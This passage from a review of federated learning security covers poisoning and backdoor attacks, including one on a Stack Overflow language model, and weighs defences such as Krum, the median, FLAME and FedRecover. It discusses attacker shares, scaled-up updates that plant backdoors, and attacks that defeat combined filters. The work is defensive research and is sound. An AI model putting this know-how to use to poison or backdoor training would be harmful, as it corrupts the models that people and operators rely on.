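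The result therefore depends on the attacker being unable to send −1,000. Peng and colleagues assume that malicious clients follow the training procedure exactly and corrupt only their labels. Their example is an organisation with a secure email system, where hostile users can mark spam as legitimate but cannot alter the software that trains the filter. They prove that mislabelled data has a bounded effect on softmax regression, a simple classifier, and their experiments suggest the same for neural networks. Under these conditions, if the data is unequal enough, no method can improve on the average by more than a constant factor, whatever share of clients has corrupted labels.

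The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues offers some independent support. On digit data divided unequally among clients that reported after each training step, the plain average kept 94.7% accuracy under the targeted attacks, compared with 75.7% for Krum and 74.9% for the median. But the attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time with the plain average and 39% with either Krum or the median, so high overall accuracy doesn't show that the plain average is safe against backdoors.

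### How many clients can an attacker control?

Nearly all of these tests assume that 10–20% of clients are malicious. If the real share is a hundred times smaller, many of the failures above may never occur, and a light defence could be enough.

Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic share of attacker-controlled users at 0.1% or less for systems the size of Gboard. Khan and colleagues tested attacks on a language model trained on posts from 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, with 50 users per round. An attacker with 20% of the users seriously damaged the plain average, but would need more than 60,000 devices. The attack had no effect when the share was small. The paper gives the threshold as 5% in one place and 2% in another, and even 2% would be almost 7,000 devices.

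This threshold does not hold for every task, since Shejwalkar and colleagues measured a large loss with only 0.01% of clients malicious. The Stack Overflow test also covered only an untargeted attack. If 0.1% of users are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, about 73 of 1,500 rounds include an attacker. That is too few to ruin the model, but a single scaled-up update can plant a backdoor, so large systems still have a reason to limit the length of updates.

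Mouri and colleagues dispute the assumption that large attacks are impractical, which rests partly on how hard it is to coordinate thousands of compromised phones without being noticed. Their attack needs no coordination, so malware could infect phones and leave each one to act alone. They cite Triada and Joker, two families of Android malware, as precedents for silent infection at scale.

This answers the objection about coordination but doesn't settle whether an attacker could infect enough devices. In a system with a billion phones, the 5% share at which several filters failed would be 50 million phones. The argument about malware also concerns phones, whereas most of the experiments simulated a few dozen to a hundred clients that all take part in every round. Mouri and colleagues also simulated 50,000 devices, and their attack again did more damage than its rivals in almost every case.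 But by default 20% of the clients were malicious, which would require infecting 10,000 devices.

If anyone can join, an attacker can add fake clients much more easily than compromise real ones, so the share of clients an attacker could plausibly control depends partly on how carefully the operator verifies new participants. Mouri and colleagues regard such verification as the main obstacle to fake-client attacks.

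The percentages of attackers in the experiments are realistic for small consortia, but the attackers themselves may not be. Mouri and colleagues consider coordinated attacks by several hospitals or companies unrealistic, because each has its own security and monitoring. A consortium therefore mainly has to plan for one or two bad members, while an open system with weak registration may have to plan for many more.

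### Combining defences

Since no single defence stops every attack, an operator may want to install several. Adding ARC to NNM recovered much of the accuracy that NNM had lost on unequal data, and adding FL-WBC to the median removed attacks that had got past it. In both cases the second module dealt with something the first did not, since ARC limits the length of updates and FL-WBC acts on poison already in the model.

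FLAME combines filtering, clipping and noise. In the benchmark, it was one of the few defences to do well against both untargeted and targeted attacks, but the XFED attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FLAME from 84% to 17%. Guo and colleagues also built a defence specifically against their own attack, using the directions of updates and the distances between them, but it did not stop the attack either.

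Two filters protect much better than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 30% of malicious updates. If their errors are independent, only 9% get past both, but if both miss the same updates, 30% still get through. A second filter also removes more honest updates, unless both filters reject the same ones. If each wrongly removes 20% of honest updates, independently of the other, only 64% remain. Two filters that both measure distance are likely to miss the same malicious updates, so adding the second can discard honest clients' data for little extra protection.

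Some combinations reduce the number of attackers that a system can tolerate. With 20 clients, these are the largest numbers allowed by the conditions that Zhang and colleagues list:

| Defence | Malicious clients tolerated out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Median | 9 |
| Krum | 8 |
| Bulyan | 4 |
| Buckets of two, then Krum | 3 |

Bulyan uses Krum to select a set of updates and then, for each parameter, averages the values closest to the median. This second step halves the number of attackers Krum can tolerate, because enough honest updates have to remain after the selection. Clipping updates at a fixed threshold before applying a robust rule voids the rule's robustness guarantee.

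Errors can also pass from one module to the next. FedRecover needs another defence, such as FLDetector, to identify the malicious clients before it rebuilds the model. Khan and colleagues simulated a detector that misses 30% of malicious clients and wrongly removes 30% of honest ones. On FEMNIST, the model had 82% accuracy without an attack and 66% after one, and FedRecover raised it only to 67%. Collecting real updates for more rounds at the start of the recovery raised it to 70%. When both error rates were 50%, every client's accuracy after recovery was below that of the poisoned model.
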